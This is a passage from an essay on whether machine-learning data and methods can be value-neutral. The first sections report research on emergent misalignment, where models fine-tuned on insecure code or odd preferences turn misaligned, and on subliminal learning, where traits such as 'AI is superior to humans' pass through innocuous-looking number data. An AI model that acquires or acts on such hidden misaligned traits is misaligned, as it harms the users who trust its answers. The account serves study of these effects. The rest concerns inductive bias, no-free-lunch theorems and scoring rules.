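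They also trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. Popular tastes did not have this effect. This result is harder to explain, because liking recorder solos does not seem malign, though Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in the data. Training on any odd answers may move a model away from its usual helpful character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that there is a single effect to explain. It compares training sets and finds that those with bad medical, sporting and financial advice are close together, while insecure code is some way off.

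The result of the educational control is also less clear than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with seven copies of a newer model, GPT-4.1, and sampled 100 answers to each question. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When they added to the questions that the answers were for a class and for legitimate purposes only, the rate rose to 7.1%. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%. In the newer model, the stated purpose had partly confined the bad behaviour to situations that resembled the training data.

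Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 25% when told to answer in a code template. A record's effect on a learner depends partly on the other records around it, and a test in the wrong setting can miss that effect.

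### Numbers and cats

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can pass between models through data with no apparent connection to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of the rest. The student started as a copy of the same base model but never saw the instruction about the animal. In the best-known case, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 12%.

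The trait usually failed to pass between different base models. The researchers offered a mathematical reason, which a simplified version can show. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights (the adjustable numbers in the model), and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights then gives it the trait. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs will differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive step size. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take the inner product with Δ:

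Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher's change, whether the inputs are about cats or numbers. If the student starts with different weights, its *J* is different and the guarantee fails. The argument applies only to small steps and to teachers whose weights have changed. In many of the experiments the teacher was given only an instruction, so the argument is at best a partial explanation.

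Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the starting point matters in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small language models called Pythia, some of which share their initial weights or the order of their original training data. They trained student models on numbers from a teacher that preferred a particular animal, then compared each student's probability of naming that animal with that of control students, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

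| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The teacher and student therefore do not need a shared starting point, but having one helps a great deal. This advantage disappeared in another version of the experiment, where the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word. Transfer is less surprising there, since those lists include probabilities for the names of animals.

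The training method matters as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on low-rank adapters, a form of fine-tuning that can change each table of weights in only a limited number of directions. In its experiments, the trait transferred most strongly at an intermediate number of directions and disappeared when training could change all the weights freely. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the intermediate peak, then showed that it came from using one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every adapter. When the researchers tuned the rate separately for each adapter, the most restricted adapters transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87%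 of the time with the most restricted adapter and 3% of the time with unrestricted training. Both figures are for the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly under that method. With 500,000 sequences, unrestricted training also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect isn't an artefact of adapters.

Another result from Nief and colleagues does not depend on the disputed peak. They fine-tuned a student model, Alibaba's Qwen, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. With one adapter setting, the student named the wolf in 50% of its answers under that instruction, 20% under an instruction identifying it as ChatGPT, and 13% with no instruction. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 9%.

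Instructing the teacher is also an unreliable way to pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried this method and found meaningful transfer of simple preferences in only one of the four models they tested, and none for a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans". They therefore developed a more robust method, which adds the bias directly to the teacher's internal activity.

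A trait can pass only through data that contain some trace of it. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then replaced all the numbers with ones drawn at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, these artificial lists still produced between 40% and 92% of the original effect. In the OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters more there. In both families, a teacher that loves cats produces slightly different numbers from one that doesn't, so the numbers are not statistically independent of the teacher's preference, even though a human reader can see no connection to cats.

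If the numbers were independent of the teacher's preference, as dice rolls would be, no student could learn the preference from them. Training on dice rolls might still change how often the student outputs "cat", since any training can have side effects, but the change could not depend on the teacher's preference. Irrelevant data is therefore neutral in this sense if "irrelevant" means statistically independent of the preference, but a human reader cannot establish that independence by inspecting the data.

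### Neutral between whom, and about what

The same idea gives a usable definition of neutral data. Suppose that the fearful forager and the hopeful mushroom seller are the only people whose interests are in dispute. The notebook is neutral between them if, given the facts about the wood, any particular set of entries would be equally likely whichever of them was in charge of it:

P(data | facts, forager in charge) = P(data | facts, seller in charge).

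A reader with a given prior will then draw the same conclusion from the same entries, whoever kept the notebook. The two of them could come close to this by agreeing on the population and the meaning of "red", rolling dice to decide where to search, and sending the specimens to a laboratory that doesn't know who picked them. The record doesn't have to be complete or free of theory. If the reader only wants to know about poison, only the entries about poison need to meet the condition, even if the seller exaggerates the yields.

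This kind of neutrality is worth having, and people often come close to it. But it covers only the stated interests and question. A toxicologist who later asks about alcohol will find that the data leave it out. It also doesn't determine what a learner will do with the data, and a learner with a strange prior can still draw strange conclusions from a fair dataset.

The condition about the question is especially hard to meet for general-purpose language models, because people ask them about almost anything. The 6,000 coding examples are about how to complete a piece of code. Training on them also changed the model's answers when the researchers asked what it would wish for, although the examples have no obvious bearing on that question.

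## The assumptions that carry a learner beyond its data

Even a notebook that is neutral between the forager and the mushroom seller lists only mushrooms that somebody has already examined. A learner has to generalise from the entries to predict anything about a new mushroom, and the entries alone never determine which generalisation to make.

### Three labels and a fourth mushroom

Suppose the wood has four kinds of mushroom: red flat, red conical, brown flat and brown conical. Each kind is either entirely poisonous or entirely safe. The forager knows that both red kinds are poisonous and that the brown flat kind is safe. She doesn't know whether the brown conical kind is poisonous.

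With two possible labels for each of the four kinds of mushroom, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them all, and her records rule out 14. In one of the remaining two, colour alone determines which mushrooms are safe, so brown conical ones are safe. In the other, only brown flat mushrooms are safe. Philosophers call this gap between data and conclusions underdetermination.

Any rule that predicts the fourth kind's label from the first three, such as "go by colour" or "choose the more common label", is right in exactly 8 of the 16 labellings. The labellings form eight pairs whose members agree about the first three kinds and differ about the fourth. A rule has the same three labels to work from in both members of a pair, so it makes the same prediction, which is right in one and wrong in the other. Even perverse rules such as "choose the rarer label" are right equally often.

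*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a similar example in which a learner predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

### Wolpert's average

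In 1996 David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind, one of several that people call no-free-lunch theorems. Let *f* be the true labelling, *S* the records, *A*(*S*) the rule that a learning algorithm *A* produces from them, and *L* the proportion of unrecorded kinds that this rule gets wrong. In the simplest case, if every labelling *f* is equally probable, then

E[*L*(*A*(*S*))] = 1/2

for every algorithm, provided the records leave out at least one kind. Wolpert's theorem extends this to labels that depend partly on chance.

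Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This has an odd consequence for cross-validation, which engineers often use to choose between models. They train each model on part of the data and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the rest. By Wolpert's reasoning, they would be just as justified in keeping the one that makes the most mistakes.

The weak point is the assumption that every labelling is equally probable. In the forager's wood, this means that the first three labels carry no information about the fourth, which rules out learning from the start. Suppose she instead thinks that simple labellings are more likely. In six of the 16, colour alone decides, shape alone decides, or all four kinds are the same. If she gives each of these six twice the probability of each of the other ten, then of the two labellings that fit her three records, the one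 in which brown conical mushrooms are safe is twice as probable as the one in which they are poisonous. She should therefore think it two-thirds likely that they are safe.

Equal probabilities also depend on how she divides up the possibilities. If she splits "poisonous" into "sickening" and "deadly" and treats the three labels as equally likely, the chance that an unknown kind is poisonous rises from a half to two thirds, even though she has learned nothing new.

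Wolpert replied that anyone who rejects the uniform average must show that the real distribution favours their own algorithm, since just as many distributions would favour its rivals. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this counts all the distributions equally, which repeats the disputed assumption one level up. They think Wolpert is the one who must justify his assumption, and this seems right, because nobody has given a good reason to believe that labels are assigned as if by coin tosses.

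### What survives without the average

A weaker theorem needs no such assumption. For every learning algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

To see why, suppose the forager has labelled only two of the four kinds, and that all four are equally common. Averaged over the 16 possible labellings, any rule mislabels at least one of the two unseen kinds, so its average error over the whole wood is at least a quarter. Its error must therefore be a quarter or more on at least one labelling. A rule that ignored the notebook and always produced that labelling would make no mistakes there. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014) prove the general version in their textbook, for any learner whose sample covers no more than half of the possible cases. The proof uses the average only to show that a bad case exists, so it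 doesn't assume that all labellings are equally likely.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell had argued in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner needs bias to generalise beyond its data. By "bias" he meant any basis for preferring one generalisation to another besides consistency with the data. A learner without bias could only keep every labelling that fits its records and take a majority vote among them on each new case. The vote on any unseen kind would be tied, as it is between the forager's last two labellings, so the learner could only reproduce labels it had already recorded.

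People now call Mitchell's biases inductive biases, to distinguish them from prejudice. He listed possible sources for them, including factual knowledge of the subject, a preference for simple generalisations, and the intended use of the result. A bias based on the intended use depends on someone's interests, whereas factual knowledge could be the same for everybody.

### A prior for everything

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer could generate, to avoid choosing assumptions case by case. His method combines the predictions of all programs that would print the records so far, halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length, so short programs dominate. If some program generates the sequence, the length of the shortest program that prints it, called its Kolmogorov complexity, limits how many wrong predictions the method can make.

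However, the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose two programs reproduce all the forager's records. The first is 10 bits long and predicts that the next mushroom is safe, and the second is 20 bits long and predicts that it is poisonous. The odds favour "safe" by 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. On a different computer, with a built-in shortcut for the second program, the lengths and therefore the odds could be reversed.

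Changing the machine changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant, because any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, as Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains. The usual reply is therefore that the choice of machine makes little difference given enough data. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and the forager has only finitely many observations. Leike also considers requiring a "natural" machine, for instance one that other machines can imitate with a short program, and finds that somebody would still have to choose the machine that sets the standard.

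The reply is even weaker for a learner that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) considers AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions, and finds that a bad choice of machine can distort its behaviour permanently. An agent that starts out convinced that brown mushrooms are deadly may never taste one, and so never learn that it was wrong. A predictor that sees the outcomes regardless of what it predicts does not have this problem.

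An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 raises a second difficulty. Suppose a prankster has a copy of the forager's program. Before each of her finds, he runs the program to see whether it will predict "poisonous" or "safe", and plants a mushroom of the opposite sort. Her program is then wrong every time. Yet the prankster follows a mechanical procedure, so a different program that copied his procedure would be right every time. A prankster could do this to any predictor that a computer can run.

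Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can run it. Its defenders reply that computers can approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that this reply undermines their earlier one, that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering because the predictor converges on the right answer. By Putnam's argument, any approximation a computer can run will fail to converge on some computable sequences. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg concludes from a generalised form of Putnam's argument that the whole attempt at universal prediction fails.

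The choice of machine need not reflect anyone's interests, since the forager might pick one because it is in the textbook. But a mushroom seller who was free to choose could pick a machine on which "safe" has a shorter description, and no finite notebook would prove him wrong about the mushrooms it leaves out.

### Whether the world is simple

A learner might need only an assumption that suits the actual world, not every possible one, and some researchers think a preference for simplicity is such an assumption. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are much simpler than Wolpert's average would suggest, and that neural networks are already biased toward simple patterns.

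Random data are nearly always incompressible. Fewer than one in 500 random strings of bits can be shortened by ten bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues used trained models to test whether the labels in real datasets can be compressed. If a model gives an outcome probability *p*, an efficient code needs about −log₂ *p* bits to record it, so the model's total log loss is roughly the number of bits needed to record all the labels. If those bits and a compressed copy of the model together take up less space than a plain list of the labels, the labels contain a pattern. This was true of most of the tabular datasets they tried, and of standard image datasets.

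The researchers also tested convolutional networks on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays. These networks are designed for pictures, where neighbouring pixels tend to be related. The researchers turned the tables into images with one pixel for each column, so neighbouring pixels had no special relation. The networks still predicted well.

Language models had the same bias toward simplicity. The team generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights were more likely to produce repetitive strings than irregular ones.

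Later work partly supports this picture. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) trains networks on larger versions of the four-mushroom puzzle and attributes their success to structure in the data combined with a preference for simple functions that is just strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex ones. But *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) finds that this preference depends on the network's components, and that designers can build networks that favour complex functions instead. The preference is therefore partly a product of design, although designers may have settled on the components that produce it because they worked.

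This is good evidence against Wolpert's average as a description of the world, but it is a weaker answer to underdetermination. Researchers mostly share datasets in which somebody expected to find a pattern, so these datasets may make the world look simpler than it is. David Hume's problem also remains, because the past success of simple rules supports using them in the future only if the future will be like the past.

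Simplicity can also leave a tie. If the forager knew only that red flat mushrooms are poisonous and brown conical ones are safe, the rules "colour decides" and "shape decides" would be equally simple, but they would disagree about red conical and brown flat mushrooms.

### From assumptions to interests

So learning needs assumptions, but defenders of the value-free ideal deny that it therefore needs interests. They hold that non-epistemic values, such as moral, political and practical aims, should play no part in drawing conclusions from evidence. Most of them accept that scientists need more than data, and allow epistemic values, which concern truth and accuracy. The usual list comes from Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

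Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that such a list cannot be enough:

1. Without assumptions about the problem, all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, so accuracy cannot favour one over another.
2. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, then need a justification that does not appeal to accuracy, and it is hard to find a purely epistemic one.
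3. Non-epistemic values are the natural candidates to fill the gap.

In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, a 2018 conference abstract, Dotan gives a good reason for starting from a theorem. Philosophers usually argue from cases in politically charged sciences, and opponents can answer that those scientists were imperfect or that physics is different. Neither answer would work against a theorem about all learning algorithms.

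The claim about equal accuracy is the easiest part of Dotan's argument to attack, because it depends on Wolpert's uniform average. Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, deny that the theorems imply it. Sterkenburg (December 2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, agrees that the uniform average begs the question. But he adds that Dotan needs only the claim that accuracy on the data cannot settle a generalisation without further assumptions, which is true.

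Sterkenburg's more important objection is that the further assumptions can be beliefs about the subject, which a learner can adopt because it wants to be accurate. He adapts an example from the philosopher John Norton, in which a chemist finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and concludes that all samples do. The conclusion goes far beyond the one observation, but it is reasonable for someone who already believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. The belief might be false, and the chemist would need other evidence for it, which would rest on other assumptions, but the belief is still not a moral or political aim.

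Dotan could ask what justifies the chain of assumptions as a whole, and if Hume was right, nothing does. A non-epistemic value would not justify it either, because the forager's wish for a safe dinner is no evidence that brown conical mushrooms are safe. As Sterkenburg says, if values could provide the missing foundation, they would have solved the problem of induction. Wishes can determine what someone ends up believing, but so can habit or a coin toss. The argument that all observation needs an interest had the same flaw.

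### Whether "epistemic" values are really epistemic

Johnson argues for Dotan's conclusion in a different way. She claims that epistemic and non-epistemic values cannot be separated in the first place, and draws two versions of this argument from the philosopher Helen Longino.

Kuhn's criteria for choosing theories favour those that are consistent with what scientists already accept. Longino's rival list favours novelty, because accepted theories had often hidden the oppression of women. In Longino's view, someone who prefers consistency in such a field is content with the status quo, and someone who prefers novelty wants to change it. If the choice between the two lists depends on social aims, then even a scientist who follows Kuhn's list has made a political choice.

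This is persuasive where the only reason to prefer one criterion is political, but there is often another reason. If a field's accepted theories rest on poor evidence about women, someone who cares only about truth should give less weight to consistency with those theories.

The other version concerns what the criteria mean in practice. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The researchers who ran the trials had ignored average differences in how the two sexes metabolise the drug. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and that many women were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Johnson argues that the original researchers were pursuing simplicity, but that what counts as simple depends on a society's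 politics, so in a society that treats men as the standard case, the simplest theory is one about men.

The case shows how an interest or a lack of interest can determine which assumptions nobody checks. It is less clear that the case dissolves the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. The assumption that one dose suits everyone was false, and blood tests could have shown this, so the researchers failed on accuracy, the first item on Kuhn's list. Seeing that the dose was wrong requires no political commitment, even if one was needed to get somebody to check.

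In a further reply, Sterkenburg divides a learning algorithm into a general learning rule, such as Bayes' rule, and an assumption specific to the subject, such as a prior. Johnson's argument relies on the social setting in which engineers choose their methods, but the mathematical justification for the general rules does not refer to any particular setting.

A common general rule is to choose, from a list of candidates, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Suppose the forager has 20 yes-or-no columns and 1,000 specimens picked at random, and considers only rules that use a single column or give every mushroom the same label. There are 2 × 20 + 2 = 42 such rules. A standard result, which Goldblum and colleagues also use, guarantees with 99% probability that none of them has a true error rate more than

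√((ln 42 + ln 100) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.065

above its error rate on the specimens. That is 6.5 percentage points. If she allowed every possible labelling of the 2²⁰ kinds that her columns can distinguish, the same formula would give a margin of about 1,900 percentage points, which is no guarantee at all. She has to restrict the list to learn anything.

The guarantee holds whatever the wood is like, as long as future mushrooms come from the same source as her specimens. It holds even if her restriction was a mistake. If no single column predicts poison well, all 42 rules will do badly on the 1,000 specimens, and she will know not to trust them. So she can try out an assumption without believing it, and the seller can check her result without sharing her fears. But the guarantee does not help her choose which list to start with. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023)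 says that such a method is justified relative to a choice of model, but not absolutely.

### Reading postcodes

Sterkenburg thinks the philosophical arguments that learning involves the learner's interests are too quick, but he concedes that anyone who builds a real system will make choices that truth does not determine.

His example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues developed in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional network on numerals from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The network's structure reflected what they knew about images. For example, a detector for a certain stroke is useful wherever the stroke appears, and a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. These assumptions are about shapes, and they help anyone who wants to read digits, for whatever purpose.

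Other choices had less to do with the truth about digits. LeCun and colleagues wanted few misreadings, but their training method needed a measure of error that changed smoothly, so they used the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. They also had to choose a mathematical function for the network's units and a range for its random starting weights. They made such choices largely for convenience, and others might have worked just as well. Treating Buffalo's envelopes as representative enough was also a judgement, and they noted that some of the errors came from handwriting styles missing from the training data.

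Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with the social and ethical values that Johnson has in mind. An important difference is that a choice made for convenience can affect the answer without favouring anybody. An engineer who picks a function because it is quick to compute may change how the program classifies an untidy 7, but has no stake in whether the result is a 7 or a 1. Sterkenburg also doubts that one can cleanly separate the design of an algorithm from decisions about what problem it should solve and which errors matter, and he thinks social aims plausibly enter through those decisions.

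Sikorski and Liu are more optimistic. They point to the Robot Scientist, described by Ross King and colleagues in 2004, which proposed hypotheses about yeast genes, designed and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. Sikorski and Liu argue that only epistemic values were involved in constructing and testing its hypotheses. The robot did consider the cost of experiments when choosing among them, but that affected which evidence it gathered, not how it weighed the evidence. The example is a good argument against the view that testing a hypothesis always requires a wish about how it will turn out, but a weaker one against Johnson, whose argument concerns the people who designed the system and gave it its background knowledge.

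Even arbitrary choices that are harmless in themselves can be used to serve an interest. A mushroom seller could train the same program from 20 random starting points and publish only the version that rates his stock safest. Each version might be defensible on its own. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, warns that philosophers who allow non-epistemic values to help justify hypotheses will have trouble condemning this kind of selection, and would have to accept some practices that have contributed to published findings failing to replicate. The forager can protect herself by asking the seller to settle the details before he sees any results, or to publish all 20 versions so that she can see how much they disagree.

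## What the loss function changes

Even if the forager and the mushroom seller agree on the records, the candidate rules and every technical detail of the program, they still need to choose a loss function. The same program can learn different things from the same records depending on that choice.

The forager's notebook lists the yields of five patches, in basketfuls, as 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12. She wants one number to represent all five. For each patch, squared loss is the square of the difference between her number and the true yield, absolute loss is the size of that difference, and zero-one loss is 0 if her number is exactly right and 1 otherwise.

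| Her number | Total squared loss | Total absolute loss | Total zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 106 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 86 | 16 | 4 |

So the best number is the mean, 4, under squared loss, the median, 2, under absolute loss, and the most common value, 1, under zero-one loss. If her number is *g*, the total squared loss is Σ(*y* − *g*)², which changes with *g* at the rate −2Σ(*y* − *g*). This rate is zero when the gaps above and below *g* cancel, which happens at the mean, 20/5 = 4. Under absolute loss, raising *g* slightly widens the gap for every patch below it and narrows the gap for every patch above it by the same amount, so the total is lowest when as many patches lie above as below. Under zero-one loss, only exact matches reduce the total, so the best number is the most common yield.

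All three numbers are correct answers to different questions. A trader who plans to strip every patch needs the mean, because 5 × 4 = 20 baskets is the total. Someone who will visit one patch at random, and loses the same amount for each basket too many or too few, should bring 2. Someone in a contest that rewards only exact guesses should say 1. Each person's interest determines which question to ask. This is harmless in itself, but the answer can mislead when it is given without the question, as when a visitor to one patch brings four baskets because a sign reads "typical yield: 4".

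### Belief first, then action

The forager can avoid the choice by keeping the whole distribution, in which two fifths of the patches yield 1 and one fifth each yield 2, 4 and 12. She can work out all three numbers from this, and answer questions she hadn't thought of, such as how many patches yield at least 4. She couldn't work out the median from the mean alone. A learner with enough memory to keep the whole distribution doesn't need to know in advance which errors will matter to its users.

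Bayesian decision theory separates belief from action in the same way. Bayes' rule does not use utilities, the numbers that measure how much an agent wants each outcome. The agent uses them only afterwards, to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Two ideal Bayesians with the same prior and records will therefore have the same posterior, even if they want different things.

Suppose the forager thinks a mushroom is poisonous with probability *p* and must either eat it or throw it away. Throwing away a safe mushroom is a false alarm, which costs her *c*_FP. Eating a poisonous one is a miss, which costs her *c*_FN. The expected cost of throwing it away is (1 − *p*)*c*_FP and the expected cost of eating it is *p* × *c*_FN. She should throw it away when

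(1 − *p*)*c*_FP < *p* × *c*_FN, that is, when *p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN).

If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, the forager's threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A dyer who risks only a rash and struggles to find more mushrooms might have the opposite losses and a threshold of 0.9. When the program gives a red cap a 0.68 probability of being poisonous, the forager throws it away and the dyer keeps it, even though they agree on that probability.

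Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) gives a version of this rule for any number of hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the agent multiplies its probability by how much better the first act would be than the second if the hypothesis were true. If the sum of these products is positive, the agent should choose the first act. Only the ratios of the differences matter, so losses of 10 and 90 would also give the forager a threshold of 0.1.

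### Counting a fear twice

The separation fails if the forager puts her costs into the training, as she did when she doubled the penalty for errors on poisonous mushrooms. Suppose she multiplies the log loss on those mushrooms by any weight *w*. If the true proportion is *p* and the program reports *q*, the average loss is

−*wp* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

Setting its rate of change to zero gives *wp*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), and so *q* = *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). With a weight of 2, a true proportion of 0.2 becomes a report of 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. The weight multiplies the odds, here doubling them from 1:4 to 1:2. She could get the same effect by entering every poisonous mushroom in the notebook twice, so that 20 poisonous and 80 safe specimens become 40 and 80 entries.

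If she forgets what she did and applies her threshold of 0.1 to the new reports, she counts her fear twice. A report of 0.1 now corresponds to a true proportion of only about 0.053, so she will throw away mushrooms that are worth eating by her own standards. The dyer, who shares none of her fear, gets the inflated figures too. In this simple case, though, anyone who knows the weight can undo the inflation by dividing the reported odds by it, which recovers 0.2.

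### When no available answer is right

The case is harder when the program has no way to report the truth. A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster who believes *p* gets the best expected score by reporting *p*, so it rewards honesty. Log loss is proper and so is squared error. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

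which is smallest when *q* = *p*. A program that can report any probability will therefore converge on the same number under either rule, given enough data.

Now suppose that 1% of mushrooms of a certain kind are poisonous, but the program can report only 0.01% or 5%. Real models have similar but less crude limits whenever the truth lies outside the set of formulas they can represent.

| Report | Squared error above the minimum | Expected log loss |
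|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0099² ≈ 0.0001 | −0.01 ln 0.0001 − 0.99 ln 0.9999 ≈ 0.092 |
| 5% | 0.04² = 0.0016 | −0.01 ln 0.05 − 0.99 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.081 |

The report of 0.01% has the lower squared error, but the report of 5% has the lower log loss. Both rules reward honesty but rank dishonest or mistaken answers differently. Log loss heavily penalises a report near zero when the event happens, whereas squared error cannot exceed 1.

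Which report is better depends on who uses it. The true risk is 1%, so someone with a threshold of 2% should eat these mushrooms, but will throw them away if told the risk is 5%. Someone with a threshold of 0.1%, for whom a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, should throw them away, but will eat them if told the risk is 0.01%.

The two scoring rules correspond to different assumptions about such users. Scale each user's costs to add up to one, so that a user with threshold *t* loses *t* from a false alarm and 1 − *t* from a miss. Eating then costs *p*(1 − *t*) on average and throwing away costs (1 − *p*)*t*, a difference of *p* − *t*. A report of *q* leads to the wrong act only if *t* lies between *p* and *q*, and the mistake then costs |*p* − *t*|. If every threshold is equally common, the average cost of the mistakes is

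∫ |*p* − *t*| d*t* (from the smaller of *p* and *q* to the larger) = (*p* − *q*)²/2,

which is half the excess squared error. If users near the extremes count for more, with weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), the same calculation gives exactly the excess log loss. The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events can in general be written as weightings of this kind. So a designer who picks a scoring rule for a limited model also picks, perhaps without noticing, whose decisions matter most.

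A Bayesian learner that ignores utilities has the same problem. Suppose it considers only the hypotheses "0.01%" and "5%", gives them even odds, and sees 100 poisonous mushrooms among 10,000. Bayes' rule compares the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to the data, which amounts to comparing their log losses, and the posterior odds for 5% come out at more than 10⁴⁹ to 1. The calculation uses nobody's utilities, but the resulting near-certainty helps the user with the 0.1% threshold and misleads the one with the 2% threshold. The classical separation is a theorem about what goes into the posterior, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner with the wrong hypotheses will serve everyone equally well.

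### Whether scientists can just report probabilities

Philosophers had argued about a similar separation in science long before machine learning. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses that evidence never fully proves, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal dose of a toxin should demand more certainty than someone testing whether a batch of belt buckles is sound. This is now known as the argument from inductive risk. Rudner thought it was too weak to argue, as others had, that science involves values because scientists choose their problems or have human failings.

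The forager's threshold is an example. If she must write either "poisonous" or "not poisonous" beside a mushroom that has a 0.3 probability of being poisonous, her choice should depend on how bad each error would be. Weighing errors doesn't always require ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a person with no practical concerns who gains *R* from each true belief and loses *W* from each false one. On average, that person does better by believing a claim with probability *p* whenever *pR* exceeds (1 − *p*)*W*. If *W* is three times *R*, the probability must be above 0.75. Even someone who cares only about truth therefore has to decide how much false beliefs matter relative to true ones, and facts about mushrooms don't determine that ratio.

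Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. For example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for a vet to give it to monkeys but not for a doctor to give it to children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for everybody, at least one of them may get the wrong advice. A cautious standard doesn't help, because it would be too strict for less risky uses. Jeffrey therefore proposed that the scientist give both of them the same probability for the hypothesis and let each apply their own utilities.

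Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey denied that reporting a probability means accepting anything about it. He seems right, at least about the arithmetic, because the forager's program can compute 0.68 without first checking whether that figure is certain enough to accept. But his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how much evidence supports a hypothesis, and he conceded that the lack of one might be fatal. He also noted that the proposal looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

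The same debate has arisen over machine learning. As Sterkenburg recounts, Johnson points out that a program for recognising human shapes needs less accuracy to switch on an office light than to steer a car, so engineers who decide how to manage errors must consult values. Jeffrey's reply works fairly well here, because one program could report probabilities to both devices, and the engineers could set the car to brake at a much lower probability than the office light requires to switch on.

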